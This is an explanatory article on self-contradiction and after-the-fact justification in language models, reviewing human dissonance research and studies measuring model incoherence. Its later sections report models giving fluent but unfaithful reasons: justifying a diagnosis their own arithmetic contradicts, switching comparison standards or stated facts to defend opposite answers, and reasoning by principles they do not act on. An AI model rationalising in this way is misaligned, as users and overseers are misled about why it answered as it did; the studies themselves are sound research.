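# Cognitive dissonance and after-the-fact justification in language models

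## What dissonance and rationalisation mean, and how a language model answers

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It sometimes gives two answers that cannot both be right and supports each with a fluent, specific argument. Researchers who study this have borrowed two ideas from psychology. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or attitudes, which pushes a person to reduce the conflict. Post-hoc rationalisation means justifying an answer with reasons that did not produce it.

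Suppose a manager pastes two short CVs into a chat and asks which applicant to hire for a laboratory job. Applicant A has eight years of laboratory experience, and Applicant B has a recent degree in the methods the laboratory uses. The model recommends A, on the grounds that most laboratory errors come from poor handling, which only practice can correct. The manager pastes the same text into a new chat, and this time the model recommends B, on the grounds that the methods change quickly and old habits are harder to correct than inexperience. Either argument would seem plausible on its own, but they weigh the same two facts in opposite ways, and neither indicates that the choice was close.

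If a colleague did this, one would suspect them of choosing an answer first and then convincing themselves it was right. Psychologists have studied that habit in people for about seventy years, and most of the later work on models is based on their experiments.

### How people square what they say with what they think

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2020), in *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, restate its premises: people feel psychological discomfort when they perceive a conflict between related cognitions (such as beliefs, attitudes or knowledge about their own behaviour), the discomfort motivates them to restore consistency, and they avoid information that would increase it. Their example is someone who eats pork chops at a family dinner while strongly disapproving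 of the meat industry. That person can reduce the dissonance by softening the attitude, adding a thought that fits the behaviour (the family would have been hurt), or deciding that one meal hardly matters. Festinger gave no firm rule for which of these a person will choose, which makes the theory rather imprecise.

It did yield one sharp and surprising prediction, though: pay people less to say something they disbelieve, and they will come to believe it more. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, derived this from a ratio. Let $D$ be the sum of the cognitions that clash with a statement someone has made, and $C$ the sum of those that fit with it, such as the reward for making it. The total dissonance is then a function of

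$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

A large reward raises $C$, so there is less conflict left to resolve and less reason to change one's mind.

To test this, they gave Stanford students an hour of deliberately tedious work. The students loaded spools onto a tray and emptied it again, then gave 48 square pegs one quarter turn after another. The experimenter asked some students to tell the next participant, who was an accomplice, that the work had been fun, and paid them either $1 or $20. An interviewer who did not know how much each student had been paid then asked how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group, who had not been asked to tell anyone the work was fun, averaged −0.45. The $20 group averaged −0.05, and the $1 group averaged +1.35, significantly higher than both.

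Festinger and Carlsmith taped the conversations to check whether the $1 students had convinced themselves by arguing harder. Raters who did not know the conditions scored the $20 students slightly higher, if anything, on every measure of what they said and how persuasively they said it, which counts against the obvious version of that explanation. The evidence is still weaker than the study's fame suggests, with 20 students per condition and significance levels of .02 and .03. The analysis also left out eleven participants, seven of them from the $1 group, and two of those seven had told the accomplice that the work was boring. Excluding people who resisted the lie could bias the comparison towards the predicted result.

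Psychologists call this kind of experiment induced compliance. A subject argues against their own view, and the experimenter then measures the subject's attitude. In most later versions, the subject writes an essay, and a large multi-laboratory project has since repeated the test.

Daryl Bem, another social psychologist, argued in 1967 that discomfort isn't needed to explain this. According to his self-perception theory, people often have no clear attitude, so they infer one from what they did and the circumstances, much as a stranger would. Being paid $20 is enough to explain why someone praised the pegs, but $1 is not, so a person paid $1 probably liked them at least a little. When Bem described the procedure to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate a participant's attitude, they also gave higher estimates for $1 than for $20.

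Several psychologists then ran tests they thought would decide between the two theories. Critics replied that each theory was flexible enough to explain the results the other predicted, which seems right for attitude ratings. But one finding fits Bem's theory better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an essay experiment after which Bem and a colleague asked participants what their attitude had been a week earlier. The participants' attitudes had changed, but they reported the new attitude as the one they had held before. If they had struggled with an uncomfortable contradiction, they should have remembered something of the struggle, unless the whole process happened outside awareness.

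### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are usually unaware of the process that produced their behaviour, and that they don't inspect it when they explain what they did. Instead, they draw on everyday theories about what causes what, and report whichever cause seems plausible. Their explanation is correct when the true cause happens to be a plausible one, but they arrive at it in the same way as they would a wrong one.

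In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers raised the possibility. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs meant to prompt particular answers to later questions. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, the students said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

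These studies show that people's reports can be wrong. An experiment with an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* gives evidence about where the reports come from. Nisbett and Wilson gave some readers the excerpt with a description of a baby's messy crib cut out. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description believed that it had added to the impact, and readers who had not seen it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people who never read a passage give the same account of its effect as people who did, those who read it probably have no privileged access to their own minds, which is philosophers' term for knowledge of one's own states that an observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack.

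Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Other psychologists rejected their pessimism altogether. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports, alongside other data, can reveal a lot about how people think.

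The word-pair effect appears only in the group averages, so it doesn't show that any particular student's explanation was false. Some students would have said "Tide" without the word pairs, and for any one of them the box may really have been the reason. To show that an individual's explanation is false, researchers need a case where the stated reason could not have been the cause.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, created such cases with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when suspicions reported only in the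 later interview were included. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the face they had rejected had, so those features cannot have been the reason for their choice. Psychologists call this confabulation, a false account of one's own reasons given without intent to deceive. A few participants, however, praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so some trace of their original choice remained.

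Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards gave evidence against the possibility that people had noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's programme, which they thought many had cited but nobody had carried on. Researchers have since tried versions of the same trick on language models.

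### How a language model produces an answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's input, called its context window, includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model uses this input to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

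The picking usually involves chance. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "A" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1. At a temperature of $T = 1$, it produces "A" about 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of producing the top-scoring token approaches 100%, though a small change in the wording of the question can still change which token scores highest.

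This alone can produce the contradictory hiring advice. If the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, two fresh chats will disagree 48% of the time, even though the model itself has not changed. A single reply is therefore weak evidence about a model, so careful experimenters sample many. In *Confident but Conflicted*, for instance, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked for each opinion ten times at a temperature of 0.5 and took the most frequent answer.

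Once "A" is in the context, the model computes every later token from text that already chooses A, so the explanation that follows is likely to be a case for A. The same would have happened with B. This doesn't mean the reasons are false. The eight years of experience may well have raised the probability of "A" before also appearing in the explanation, in which case the explanation is faithful, because it names a factor that caused the answer. A reader can't tell from the reply alone whether this happened.

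Two stages of training shape how a language model answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, so it can continue a document in almost any voice. In chat training, they then use example conversations and ratings of replies to make it answer as a helpful assistant. Raters can see whether a reason is clear and relevant but generally not whether it was the real one, so this training rewards a plausible reason about as much as a true one.

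A chat also differs from a human conversation in what carries over. When a user asks "why did you pick A?", the model has the text of its earlier answer and whatever it can compute from that text. Experimenters can exploit this with a prefill, which is text they write into the model's turn in the same format as its own output. A new chat carries over nothing unless the developer has added a memory feature.

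Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This reverses the order in the hiring example, where the verdict came before the argument. Because the reasoning is then part of the context, it can influence the answer, but finding out whether it does in a given case requires an experiment.

Between input and output, the model's layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from them. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained theirs on the final layer's activations to separate correct from incorrect answers. They note that a model may not use the information a probe finds, and may contain information a probe fails to find. Researchers can also change activations instead of only reading them. In concept injection,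 they add the activation pattern for a concept, such as "ocean", and observe how the model's output changes.

### What researchers on language models mean by "dissonance"

In its loosest sense, "dissonance" means conflicting outputs. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) describes experiments that give models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 contradictory or changing prompts and look for hedging, over-justification or sudden shifts of position. The two hiring recommendations would count as dissonance in this broad sense, but only the manager, who has seen both chats, can see the conflict. Neither chat's context contained the other answer, so the model had nothing to reconcile.

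Liu and colleagues use "dissonance" to mean a mismatch between a model's output and its internal representation. They took the most probable answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared them with the answers that a probe read from the same models' activations. On one collection of true and false assertions, GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. On a set of general yes-or-no questions, the outputs were right 61.8% of the time and the probe 62.5%.

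Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements between the probe and the output, at least one of the two had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare except on the assertions. (The researchers call a confident wrong output paired with a low-confidence probe "confabulation", which has little to do with psychologists' use of the term.) The results therefore mostly don't fit the idea that the model knew the truth and said something else, and even where the mismatch is large, it rarely looks like a conflict between two firm beliefs. These models are small by today's standards, and the proportions may differ in newer ones.

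Qi and Lerman use "dissonance" differently, to mean a conflict between a model's prior answer and new evidence, and they contrast their usage with that of Liu and colleagues. They recorded four models' opinions on twelve health claims, then presented each model with a counter-claim. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supporting evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a multi-site randomised trial. They say a model can resolve the dissonance by moving towards the counter-claim, moving further from it, or keeping its opinion. Their measure is the shift in opinion divided by the product of two scores, one for the source's authority and one for the quality of the evidence.

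No part of that measure represents discomfort. The set-up does resemble human studies of dissonance, in which researchers also give people information that contradicts their beliefs and watch them refute or misread it. But any sensible reader would move towards a well-supported counter-claim, whether or not they felt tension. By contrast, the revealing result in the 1959 experiment was that people changed their opinions more when the inducement was weaker.

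In Festinger's sense, a tension is dissonance only if it is felt. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues point out that every major revision of the theory has kept the negative emotional state as its starting point. That state is hard to establish even in people. Festinger and Carlsmith inferred it from the ratings rather than measuring it. In *Vicarious Dissonance*, Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2024) report that researchers still disagree about when dissonance occurs and how to measure it. Their meta-analysis covered 24 studies of people who watched a member of their group act inconsistently. Between-group comparisons showed the predicted change in the observers' attitudes but not the predicted discomfort.

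Researchers studying people can take physical measurements as well as rely on what people say. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which participants accepted painful electric shocks for a poor reason. Their skin responses to the shocks were weaker than those of participants who had a good reason, although they did not report significantly less pain. The closest equivalent to a skin measurement for a language model is a probe on its activations, but a researcher would first have to decide which pattern of activations counts as discomfort.

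## How to make a model contradict itself, and how to measure it

Pasting the same two CVs into two chats can produce a contradiction, but only by luck. Researchers get contradictions more reliably by changing the question so that the right answer either stays the same or reverses. They usually ask the two versions in separate chats, so that the first answer isn't in the context when the model gives the second.

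### Ways to elicit a contradiction

The simplest way to change a question is to negate it. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that LLaMA-2 70B, an older model, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" An experimenter can also reword the question, which should leave the answer unchanged, for example by asking "What is the probability that this battery fails?" in one chat and "How likely is this battery to fail?" in another.

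An experimenter can also keep the facts and change the frame. For example, "Ninety in a hundred patients survive this operation. Should my father have it?" becomes "Ten in a hundred patients die in this operation. Should my father have it?" Changing the model's role is a riskier test, because a model that plays its part well should give different answers. If it is asked "You are the landlord's lawyer. Is this deposit clause fair?", it should answer differently than it would as the tenant's lawyer. The answers only conflict if the prompt asks for an assessment that shouldn't depend on the role, such as "Setting your client's interests aside, is this clause lawful?"

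Another method compares what a model states with what it writes when it continues a text. The experimenter first asks "What is the probability that two fair dice sum to 7?" The experimenter then gives the model "Two fair dice are cast. The sum of their faces is" to complete, and records the probability it assigns to "7" and to every other total.

An experimenter can test values the same way, by asking "How important is it to be honest with colleagues?" and later prompting the model with "A colleague wants to know if I liked her talk. I thought it was poor. Write my reply."

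Experimenters can also reverse a comparison, push back on an answer, plant an answer that the model did not give, or have the model write an essay against its stated opinion.

### The coherence measure

Let $s$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" to a claim, and $n$ the probability that it answers "yes" to the claim's negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so coherence requires

$$s + n = 1$$

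A coherent model can still contradict itself often. If the two chats are independent, the model says yes to both questions with probability $sn$ and no to both with probability $(1-s)(1-n)$. The sum of these is the probability that two sampled answers contradict each other.

| Yes to claim | Yes to negation | Sum | Yes to both | No to both | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 4.75% | 4.75% | 9.5% |
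| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 56% | 6% | 62% |

At 0.5 and 0.5 the model is perfectly coherent, yet half of its sampled pairs are contradictory. This is what one would expect from someone who doesn't know the answer and guesses each time. At 0.8 and 0.7 the contradiction rate is only a little higher, but the sum exceeds 1 by 0.5, and the model accepts both statements about nine times as often as it rejects both. That is a systematic bias towards yes. A bare contradiction rate hides this difference, while the sum picks it up, because

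$$sn - (1-s)(1-n) = s + n - 1$$

The deviation from 1 is the rate of double yeses minus the rate of double noes. Guessing produces equal numbers of each, so they cancel.

A model can be coherent and still be wrong. One that gives 0.95 to "an albatross is a mineral" and 0.05 to its negation passes the test because the two probabilities sum to 1. Deviations from 1 can cancel when averaged across questions, for example +0.3 on one and −0.3 on another, so researchers report the average absolute deviation as well as the signed one.

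In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied this measure to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each a short text with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For instance, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

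Li and colleagues measured the probabilities Qwen gave to a statement and its negation in two ways. When they took the probabilities from the first token of Qwen's answer, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs and accepted both in 4. When Qwen instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average difference fell to 0.122 and the bias reversed, with Qwen accepting both in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10. A bias towards yes or no may therefore come at least partly from how the experimenter extracts the answer, so anyone reporting a contradiction rate should say which method they used. Qwen's reasoning was switched off in these tests, and the rates may differ in ordinary use.

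### Controls for a sound test

An experimenter first has to rule out chance. If $s$ and $n$ are estimated from ten samples of each question, a perfectly coherent model whose true values are both 0.5 would show an average absolute deviation of about 0.18 from sampling alone. With a hundred samples of each, this falls to about 0.06. Reading token probabilities directly avoids most of the problem, though repeated requests to the same model can still return slightly different numbers. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that this variation would produce a deviation of 0.013 in a coherent system. Jev's deviation was 0.064, about five times as large.

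Repeating a prompt does not show how much the answer depends on its wording. Li and colleagues used only one wording for each negation, but they also asked about the other two labels together ("either X or Y"), which is equivalent to "not Z" when exactly one label applies. Jev's answers to the two versions differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its deviation on negated pairs, so some of the apparent failure of logic may be sensitivity to phrasing.

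Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two in seven current models. He gave them short records, such as the track record of a news source, and asked for several related probabilities in separate chats. The answers should obey a rule called the law of total probability. If $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the possible cases, the probability of an event $A$ is the average of its probabilities in the separate cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

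$$P(A) = \sum_k P(A \mid c_k)\,P(c_k)$$

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true if the source is not. Together, these answers imply a $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$ chance that the report is true. If the model gives 60% when asked directly whether the report is true, its answers are incoherent, even though any two of them are consistent with each other.

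Potash expressed each gap in log-odds (near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points) and asked some items in three wordings. The model's answers are unstable if an item's gap scatters around zero as the wording changes, but its judgements don't fit together if the gap stays on one side of zero. To estimate the persistent part, he averaged each item's gap over the three wordings, squared the average, and subtracted a third of the variance due to rewording, because that much remains after averaging three wordings.

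GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's persistent part was only 0.11, with an interval that included zero, whereas Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging repeated answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency, but not Gemini's.

Potash's results are also among the most recent on how often current models are incoherent. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were on average within 2 percentage points of what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, at 0.37 log-odds. Models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. The failures appeared when a model had to infer something unstated and reason through it. The main comparison used only 90 items, so the ranking of the middle models is uncertain. Still, contradictions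 like the albatross one seem to have mostly disappeared from the strongest models, at least when they reason before stating a probability.

Researchers also need to check that the two questions really conflict. The albatross example is weaker than it looks because English speakers often use a negative question to invite agreement, so "yes" to "Is an albatross not an organism?" can mean that it is one. Li and colleagues avoided this by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" They also worried that a model might misread the double negative "not contradiction", since "contradiction" was one of their labels. Leaving out the labels with this problem raised Qwen's average deviation from 0.293 to 0.385, so misread double negatives don't explain its incoherence. Vague terms cause a similar problem, since someone who answers "no" to both "Is he tall?" and "Is he short?" may be describing a man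 of average height.

The last control separates ignorance from bias. If a model is only uncertain, both its probabilities should be near 0.5 and still sum to 1. Li and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by how far the answer to the positive question was from 0.5. Jev's incoherence almost vanished when its answer was clear, with the average deviation falling from 0.142 in the least confident group to 0.018 in the most confident. Its uncertain answers leaned towards yes, so ignorance alone doesn't explain them. Qwen's deviation, read from the first token, hardly changed with confidence (0.296 in the least confident group and 0.272 in the most). On average it gave a probability of 0.11 to the statement that a label was "entailment", which implies 0.89 for the statement that it was not, but it gave that statement only 0.42. This looks much more like a bias in how Qwen handles the question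 than uncertainty about the text.

Incoherence can nonetheless indicate that a model doesn't know the answer. In all seven models Potash tested, items with larger gaps tended to have less accurate direct answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. The gap is still useful because computing it doesn't require the answer key.

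None of these tests works well as pass or fail. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that read probabilities from models' activations and required them to satisfy four inequalities at once, with almost no margin for error. No model did so in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area. A pass-or-fail result like this doesn't show whether a model is slightly or badly off, so the size of the deviation is more informative.

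### Stated answers against completions

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares models' stated answers with what they write when continuing a text. The paper's first title was a question about whether models exhibit cognitive dissonance, but the revised title omits that phrase. The revised version tests ten open-weight models from late 2024 and 2025 on about 1,300 scenarios involving dice, coins, arbitrary choices and medical statistics. Each scenario appears both as a multiple-choice question about a probability and as an unfinished text that stops just before the outcome. For the unfinished text, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the possible outcomes with the true ones.

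The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their completions were often wrong. When told that two options labelled with letters were equally likely, Llama-3.3-70B gave "A" a probability of 72% and Gemma 3 27B gave it 99%. Mentioning an earlier, unrelated die roll distorted the predictions for the next roll.

Their main example concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among staff on surgical wards and elsewhere, and adds that 18% of staff work on surgical wards. When asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then gave it the same statistics and the start of an answer, ending with "Sam is most likely to suffer from". It assigned a probability of 99.08% to continuing with "anxiety", although burnout is more likely.

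The model then tried to justify its diagnosis of anxiety after the fact. It correctly calculated the rates as 14.56% for burnout, 10.54% for anxiety and 5.36% for depression, which contradicted the diagnosis, but then declared that anxiety was still the highest.

The comparison between the two prompts shows a contradiction less clearly than this one reply does. One prompt asks how likely anxiety is, and the other asks which of three conditions is most likely. Someone has to work out the figure for burnout to see that "11%" and "anxiety" conflict. A model could get the first question right and the second wrong because the second needs more arithmetic, without holding two conflicting views. The unfinished sentence is also a prefill that forces the model to name a condition before calculating anything. A model that did the arithmetic first, as many current models would, might well avoid the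 mistake.

The dice and coins present a separate difficulty, because a language model predicts text about a roll rather than the roll itself. People who write about die rolls may favour some numbers or avoid repeating the last one. A model that has learned this could predict the text well while still representing the die as fair. Mondal and colleagues argue that the probabilities matter anyway because they determine what the model writes. That is a good reason to worry about a medical assistant, but the probabilities are weaker evidence about what the model represents as true.

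They also counted only the probabilities of the expected outcome words and rescaled them to sum to 1. For dice, this discarded an average of no more than 2% of the total probability for any model. For Mistral-Small-24B on the medical scenarios, it discarded about 25%, partly because the model gave some probability to putting the diagnosis in bold.

### Prompts that invite contradiction

Akash Kundu and Rishika Goswami used open-ended prompts in *AI Through the Human Lens*, hoping to catch subtler conflicts than questions with a calculable answer would. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios meant to provoke dissonance, and GPT-4o mini expanded them into 200 variations. Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 responded, and Llama 3.1 405B scored the responses for contradiction, internal consistency, complexity of rationalisation and sensitivity to context.

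The contradiction scores were low, from 0.735 for DeepSeek to 1.455 for Llama on a scale of 0 to 4. The rationalisation scores were high, between 2.2 and 2.4 out of 3. In total, 86% of DeepSeek's responses, 79.5% of Mixtral's and 59.5% of Llama's fell in the "low dissonance" category, based on the judge's total scores. Kundu and Goswami take this to mean that the models contradict themselves fairly rarely and cover the contradictions with rich justifications.

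The scoring doesn't support much of this. Under the rubric, a more coherent response gets a higher score for internal consistency, which raises its total dissonance score. The reported consistency scores are between 0.05 and 0.235 out of 2, which would mean the responses were almost completely incoherent, yet the same judge found them barely contradictory. Perhaps the judge scored internal consistency backwards.

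The total also includes rationalisation, which accounts for about two-thirds of DeepSeek's average if the total is a plain sum. A model that explains itself at length therefore looks more dissonant than one that answers briefly. Chat models tend to give long explanations whatever the prompt, so showing that they were rationalising a conflict would require comparing these responses with responses to similar prompts that contain no conflict.

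Their framing experiment is more informative. They wrote 230 pairs of questions that differed only in positive or negative wording, and the judge decided whether each model's two answers contradicted each other. The contradiction rates were 19.2% for DeepSeek, 24.6% for Llama and 25.0% for Mixtral. These figures appear to leave out pairs in which the model hedged by saying it was only an AI, which a separate table covers. Adding them back raises Llama's rate to 34.3% and changes the others by less than one percentage point.

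It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to the framing. Two chats with identical wording would also disagree some of the time, and that baseline would have to be subtracted from the totals. Some pairs may not have been real opposites either, since one model generated them and another judged the answers.

### Stated values against actions

A model's values are harder to test than its probabilities, because no equation links a general value to a particular act. Economists have a similar problem with people, whose stated preferences often differ from the ones their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

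*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) presents ValueActionLens, a test of whether models' actions match their stated values. Six models first stated how strongly they held various values, then chose actions in situations set in different cultures and social contexts. The actions matched the stated values poorly, and the size of the gap varied with the value, culture and topic.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they reason before acting. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote dialogue. The gap between stated values and behaviour persisted in both proprietary and open-weight models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that the model produces principled reasoning but doesn't act on it.

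Some of the gap probably reflects trade-offs between values rather than inconsistency. A person who values honesty highly may still tell a colleague that her poor talk had some good points, because they value kindness too. Unless the experimenter knows how a model weighs one value against another, a single tactful reply can't show that it has broken its own principle. A stricter test would have to establish that weighting in advance.

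Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for decisions under uncertainty, though not for moral values. In one of their settings, a model decides whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They told it to test if the probability of disease exceeds one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to treat testing as a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value would test the same patients under all three instructions.

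They repeated this with other thresholds, and with decisions about a social deduction game and forecasts of social science experiments. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B changed their effective threshold with the framing, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested this way. Smolin and Wilder point out that the weaker models' reluctance to bet need not be irrational, since a risk-averse person would show it too.

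## Plausible reasons for opposite answers

The tests so far mostly compare a model's answers and ignore the reasons it gives for them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) examined both by asking models questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and, in separate conversations, "Is Y larger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time. Earlier researchers studying unfaithful explanations had mostly planted a misleading hint or edited the model's reasoning, but this study did neither.

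### How the reversed questions work

The questions cover 29 sets of facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of US counties. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted hard questions with definite answers, so they kept only fairly obscure items, required at least two web sources for each fact, and chose items whose values were close but not too close. They then used GPT-4o to discard ambiguous questions and any pair where giving the same answer to both versions would not be a contradiction, which left 4,834 pairs.

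The researchers put each question to each model ten times, telling the model that the question had a clear yes or no answer and asking for step-by-step reasoning. They called a pair of questions unfaithful if it met three conditions. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Second, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions with the same property and comparison (say, which of two books is longer). Third, the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

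A model that doesn't know the answer should do about equally badly on both questions, so the first condition filters out most guessing. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would still meet that condition on about 4% of pairs, though the other two conditions would remove some of these. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from eight of the models with lower rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so perhaps a quarter of the original flags for those models were due to chance in the sampling.

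The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. These are the shares of pairs that met all three conditions:

| Model | Flagged pairs | Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
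| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token reasoning | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, generally did better than ordinary ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had a rate of 0.37%, compared with 1.23% for V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% to almost zero with reasoning switched on. But GPT-4o, an ordinary model, did as well as R1. The "Qwen 32B" in the table seems to be QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, because the researchers use that name when they recheck its results.

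Claude's best score also slightly overstates its consistency, because with the smaller reasoning budget it failed to give a clear answer at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. Declining to answer is sensible when a model doesn't know, but it doesn't show that the model reasons consistently. When the researchers let models answer "N/A", ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, while GPT-4o mini's only fell from 13.49% to 12.81%.

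Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the low rates. A human annotator judged that about 2% of the pairs that passed the filter were still ambiguous. This is far below GPT-4o mini's rate but above nine of the sixteen rates in the table. One of the researchers' own examples, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the larger budget, concerns the city of Mérida, whose area is 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source. The results for the weaker models are therefore solid, but a rate of 0.25% can't be distinguished from the effect of a few badly posed questions.

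### How the arguments are made to fit

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern.

When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model should have answered yes by the same reasoning. Instead, it answered no again, on the grounds that the two places were on different continents and too far apart for either to be meaningfully south of the other. Both answers place the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, but they use different standards of comparison. If the objection about continents were valid, it would have applied equally to the first question.

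Across 200 runs of each question, the model answered no to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 99% on the first and 37% on the second, a gap of 62 points. If one of the model's answers to each question is drawn at random, both will be no 62% of the time and both will be yes only 0.4% of the time. On the coherence measure, the two probabilities of yes sum to 0.38 instead of 1.

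DeepSeek R1 switched standards less obviously. When asked whether Carson City was north of Cape May County, it often compared the city with the county's northernmost point and answered no. When asked whether the county was north of the city, it used the county's main latitude, which is slightly south of the city, and again answered no.

In other pairs, the stated facts changed between answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* was longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and yes when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages in response to both questions. It put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question, and at around 600 in all ten answers to the second.

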